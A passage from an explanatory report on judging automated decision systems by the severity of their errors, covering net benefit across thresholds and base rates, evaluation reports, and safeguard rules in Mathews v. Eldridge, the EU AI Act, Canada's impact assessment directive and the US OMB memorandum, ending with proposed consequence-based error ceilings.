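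He and colleagues found that the approach gained nothing where all failures were about equally bad or where extra computing didn't help. On mathematics problems, choosing by difficulty worked better unless the worst errors were about 30 times as bad as the mildest.

An agency with too few experienced reviewers has the same problem. When HMRC ran short of these reviewers, it could have kept running its early payroll check for the families who would suffer most from losing the money, if it had a way to identify those families.

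### When the evaluator doesn't know the pipeline

A vendor or benchmark developer can object that errors can't be weighted by their consequences before a system is in use. A company that tests a license plate reader doesn't know whether its customers will call the registered owner or surround the car. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* acknowledges that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold isn't tied to the harms of a particular action in a particular setting.

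The objection is valid for a single weighted score. A company that chose one cost ratio for all its customers would be making the same mistake as one that shipped a single default threshold. But it can publish results over the whole range of cost ratios and let each customer find the result for its own. Vickers and colleagues make a related point about thresholds. If nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, they argue, nobody can use the prediction to make a decision.

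Sometimes one system is better at every threshold that anyone might use, so the pipeline doesn't matter. When the better system depends on the threshold, the evaluator can report where the ranking changes, for example that A is better if a false flag is less than a quarter as bad as a miss. The evaluator can do this without knowing what any particular police force does with the flags.

Not knowing the local base rate is a bigger problem than not knowing the cost ratio. Suppose models A and B keep the same error rates but are used in a place where only 10 people in 1,000 are real cases. Model A now finds 8 of them with 110 false flags, and model B finds 6 with 22. At a threshold of 0.1, A's net benefit falls to −0.004 and B's to 0.004. Model B now ranks above model A, and using A is worse than flagging no one, although the software and the cost ratio are the same. Vendors should therefore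 publish the share of real cases found and the false positive rate at each setting, so that customers can recalculate net benefit with their own base rate.

A laboratory test can't measure cascade severity, because that depends on what people do after the flag, which may change. The results of HMRC's pilot stopped being a guide once HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. Only the agency can measure cascade severity, and it needs to do so again whenever it changes a step. A buyer could make this repeated measurement a condition of using the system, much as hospitals keep recording a drug's side effects after it has passed its trials.

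### What an evaluation report could contain

The medical study *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026), about sending heart patients straight for an invasive examination, already shows much of the format. It gives net benefit for thresholds from 0 to 0.95, alongside the results of referring everyone and referring nobody, and the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. A city council can discuss counts of people more easily than a net benefit of 0.058. Readers can also apply their own weighting to the counts, so a report should include them even if it gives a weighted score.

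The agency would add the number of errors at each stage, from the first flag to the final consequence. For the plate readers in Los Angeles, it would count how many wrongly flagged cars officers stopped and how often they drew guns. For Baltimore County's gun detector, it would count the cancelled alerts that still led to a police response, as happened at Kenwood.

The report should also name the uses for which no threshold is good enough. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a limit of 5% errors among accepted answers and ran 462 tests across all their models, methods and amounts of data. In none of them could they find a confidence threshold that was guaranteed to meet the limit. On this evidence, a hospital that needs that level of reliability should not let these systems answer without review.

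In the three invented pipelines from the start, the precision a model needs to break even is about 5% if a flag leads to a letter, 75% if it can lead to a stop at gunpoint, and 93% if it can lead to a month in detention. Model A is the better choice for the letters. Model B would only break even for the stops, because its precision is 75%. Neither model should be used in the detention pipeline, and the report should say so explicitly.

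The detention verdict would change if the agency improved its later checks. If those checks caught 49 of every 50 wrong flags instead of 45, without clearing any real cases, the average harm of a false flag would drop from 250 points to 50, and the threshold would fall from 93% to about 71%. Model B, unchanged, would then be just good enough. If a report states this condition, the agency can see what it has to fix before it switches the system on.

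## Laws that set safeguards by consequence

Few laws require an agency to write such a report, but several require stronger safeguards where a wrong decision would do more harm. Similarly, under the threshold formula, a more harmful action needs more certainty. The US Supreme Court, the European Union, the Canadian government and the White House budget office have each written such safeguard rules, but none of the rules limits the error rate itself.

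### A hearing before the money stops

George Eldridge had received US disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and told him it thought he had recovered. He disagreed in writing, but the government ended his payments. He sued, arguing that the constitution entitled him to a hearing first. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two, as FindLaw's *Mathews v. Eldridge* records. The Court told judges to consider three factors, which vLex's *Mathews v. Eldridge* lists:

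- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, which includes the cost of those safeguards

The Court gave no formula, but the factors fit one. An extra safeguard is worth requiring when

fall in the risk of error × harm of an error > cost of the safeguard per case

The severity of an error can change which safeguards the Constitution requires, even if the error rate stays the same. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare, because welfare recipients live "on the very margin of subsistence". In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, as long as recipients could have one afterwards and get back pay if they won. It reasoned that disabled workers were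 likely to need the money less, and that a hearing adds little when doctors' written reports settle most cases. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. The majority had estimated the harm to a typical recipient, and Eldridge's was much worse.

The Court was also wary of error rates. The two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% among reconsidered decisions that people appealed. The higher figure excludes everyone who gave up before that appeal, while the lower one counts their cutoffs as correct. People could also add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the agency had misjudged the original file. Justice Powell wrote that "bare statistics" rarely measure fairness well, and he gave the rates limited weight.

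The test is easier to apply to MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system. Its fully automated fraud findings had an error rate about 45 percentage points higher than findings in which staff took part. Staff involvement may explain only part of that gap, so suppose that having staff review each case first would have cut the risk of error by 20 points and cost $50 per case. The review would then have been worth requiring if a wrongful fraud finding caused more than $250 of harm, and the claimant in the earlier example faced a bill of up to $10,500. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants proceed with a lawsuit arguing that Michigan's procedure was unconstitutional.

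But *Mathews* governs procedure, so Michigan could probably have met its test by giving proper notice and a prompt hearing, even if MiDAS had kept averaging people's wages.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Legislators weighed most of this in advance by listing the purposes that make a system high-risk. The list includes identifying people at a distance by their faces, deciding who receives public benefits or must repay them, forecasting reoffending, and ranking job applicants. It does not appear to include reading license plates, so a camera whose alerts send armed officers after a driver may face fewer requirements than software that ranks job applicants.

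The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and its provider to declare that level in the instructions for use. Its *Recital 74* ties the expected level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 also requires providers to test against thresholds that they choose themselves beforehand. A face search that wrongly matches one in 20 strangers could comply if no other system does better.

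The Act's most specific safeguard covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains the rule by the "significant consequences" of an incorrect match for the person concerned. The rule helps much less if both people only compare the same two photographs. In a case like Angela Lipps's, that comparison would not reveal that she had been in Tennessee on the day of the thefts.

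*Article 14* also exempts policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. These are the settings in which a wrong match is most likely to lead to detention or deportation. A stadium that lawfully scanned visitors' faces would need two people to confirm a match, while police outside it might need only one if the law granted them the exemption.

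The main argument for the exemption is that a border guard on a night shift may have no colleague to ask, and a dangerous person could leave during the delay. That argument is much weaker for searches of stored photographs. British police, whom the Act doesn't bind, run about 25,000 of those searches a month. If a second review took two minutes, reviewing them all would take about 830 hours a month, or five or six full-time staff for the whole country. Even with the exemption, the Act forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because of a match, which is close to the rule in Detroit's settlement.

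The Act comes closest to the threshold formula in its rules on live face recognition in public places. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows that police must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm if they don't use the system and the effects on people's rights if they do. However, they weigh these when deciding whether to switch the cameras on, not when responding to an alert.

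Article 5 already applies, but the high-risk duties, including the two-person rule, do not yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list, including those for law enforcement. For AI inside products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards for compliance. Those standards could include numerical error limits, though the Act doesn't require any.

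### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment for each system and publish the results before launching it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or only support them. The directive also covers systems that follow fixed rules, as Robodebt and MiDAS did.

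The assessment is a questionnaire that covers a system's effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score also depends on how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. As a percentage of the maximum, it puts the system on one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. An older version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, describes the effects at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

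If a Canadian department copied HMRC's child benefit checks, its answers on the form would depend on whether it filled it in before the launch or after seeing the results.

| Question | Answer before launch | Answer after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Are the effects reversible? | Yes, the department backdates payments | Mostly, but not missed rent or weeks of worry |
| How long do they last? | Days | Weeks or months |
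| How large is the economic effect? | A form to fill in | About £40 a week lost for an average family |
| Who decides? | Staff | Staff who can't tell a cancelled holiday from emigration |

The "before" answers are close to HMRC's own forecast. If they scored 40% and the "after" answers 55%, the same system would be at level 2 with the first set of answers and level 3 with the second. At both levels the department must consult at least one outside expert, according to peer review guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). At level 3 a person must also make the final decision, but at level 2 the software may. Level 4 needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, according to the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*.

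Level 3 would have done little to protect British families, because HMRC staff already made each decision to suspend payments. The families needed HMRC to check payroll records and ask them before it stopped the money, and no level requires those steps to come first. The scoring is also weak because a department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, such as consultation and documentation, gets a 15% reduction in its score. That reduction could move the 55% system back to level 2, where no person has to make the final decision.

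The directive would have helped more with the changes Britain made next, because it requires a department to update its assessment when a system's function or scope changes. A Canadian department that moved the payroll check or lengthened the search of travel records should have gone back to the questionnaire.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

In the US, the rules are set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, binds federal agencies but not city police or school districts. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that a long list of uses is high-impact, including face recognition,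 vehicle tracking, weapon detection, risk scores for bail and immigration detention, and benefit fraud detection. The memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a federal version of Robodebt.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before using it, with plans that reflect expected real-world results
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
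- monitor it for harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

OMB requires an agency to have a plan to stop using a system that is not performing at "an appropriate level". Like the EU, it does not set a number for that level.

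An agency can avoid some or all of these practices in three ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. An agency can also run a system as a pilot of limited scale and duration, or decide that a listed system is not high-impact. This last route is easy to argue for in police-style uses. An agency that calls a face match a lead can say that the match was not a principal basis for the arrest, even if the officers would never have heard of the person without it.

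The deadline for the practices was 3 April 2026. Around that time, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Department of Energy had one of the few waivers, for a document search tool. The department and the Environmental Protection Agency had also reclassified systems as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a system is easier and exempts it from all seven practices at once.

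The Department of Homeland Security had the most at stake. In January, according to FedScoop, ICE was using Mobile Fortify on the street while its impact assessment was unfinished. The department missed the April deadline and published its updated list of systems in July, with most of the risk sections filled in. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes to the list:

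- ICE moved a plate reader tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".
- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers, gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed.
- ICE retired the Hurricane Score, which rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases went on.

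The rules have since loosened. In August the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). A new Homeland Security directive, which took effect in September, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans. In *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. But the waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so waivers of OMB's seven practices should still need annual renewal and a public summary. Bowman's objection is strongest for the department's own bans, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance.

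The public summaries help only if agencies publish them properly. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### Suspicion and hassle

American police law has something like an error limit, but only for one kind of rate. Jane Bambauer's *Hassle* (2015) distinguishes suspicion, the chance that a search or stop turns out to be right (its precision), from hassle, the chance that an innocent person will be searched or stopped. Courts consider suspicion, as they did in the rulings on armed stops and on arrests after a face match, but seldom count how many other people the same method burdens.

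Suppose a city has 100,000 innocent drivers. Detectives working by hand stop 50 drivers and are right about 20 of them. Suspicion is 40%, and hassle is 0.03% because they stopped 30 innocent people. The city then buys software that leads to 1,000 stops, of which 600 are right. Suspicion rises to 60%, so each stop should be easier to justify in court. But police now stop 400 innocent people, so hassle is about 13 times as high.

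Bambauer argues that courts have kept hassle low by accident. They require evidence about the particular suspect, and police can't gather that for everyone because it takes too much work. Software removes that limit, so she wants courts to restrict hassle directly. A police department could answer that the software also catches 30 times as many offenders, a benefit that a limit on hassle leaves out. Hassle also counts a two-minute chat the same as a stop involving a shotgun. Multiplying hassle by severity corrects this and gives the harm per innocent person checked.

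### Fixed error ceilings

A legislature could turn that product into a ceiling for each use. Suppose it allowed 0.001 points of harm per innocent person checked, the amount the letters caused in the invented example of three pipelines. The same severity figures would then give very different limits for different uses.

| Consequence | Severity | Largest share of innocent people who may suffer it | Innocent cases needed to show this |
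|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary letter | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Stop at gunpoint | 200 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Month in detention | 5,000 | 1 in 5 million | 15 million |

Aircraft regulators already set limits by consequence. They expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they accept milder failures more often. A numerical limit would also take the decision away from AI providers and agencies, which benefit from a lenient standard. They now decide for themselves what accuracy is "appropriate", so a court or a journalist has little to hold them to.

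Very low error limits are hard to prove, as the last column of the table shows. A test of n innocent cases that produces no errors shows with about 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 3/n. The British laboratory's 3,914 face searches for people not on file produced no false matches at the strictest setting, which shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,300. Proving a limit of one in millions would take a far larger test, or years of use in which innocent people bore the errors.

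A ceiling on the software's error rate would also not cover harm caused by outdated records, as in Los Angeles, or by a missed cancellation, as at Kenwood. If the ceiling applies only to false alarms, it doesn't limit misses either. And an agency that must keep its error rate below a ceiling has a reason not to look for its mistakes.

A ceiling makes the most sense where the consequence is severe and hard for the agency to miss. Wrongful stops at gunpoint meet both conditions. Los Angeles's license plate readers check enough cars to test a ceiling of 1 in 200,000 within days, if officers record when they draw their guns. A city could suspend armed responses to alerts whenever the rate exceeded the ceiling, and let the police choose how to stay under it, such as by checking the plate themselves, clearing old records or keeping their guns holstered.
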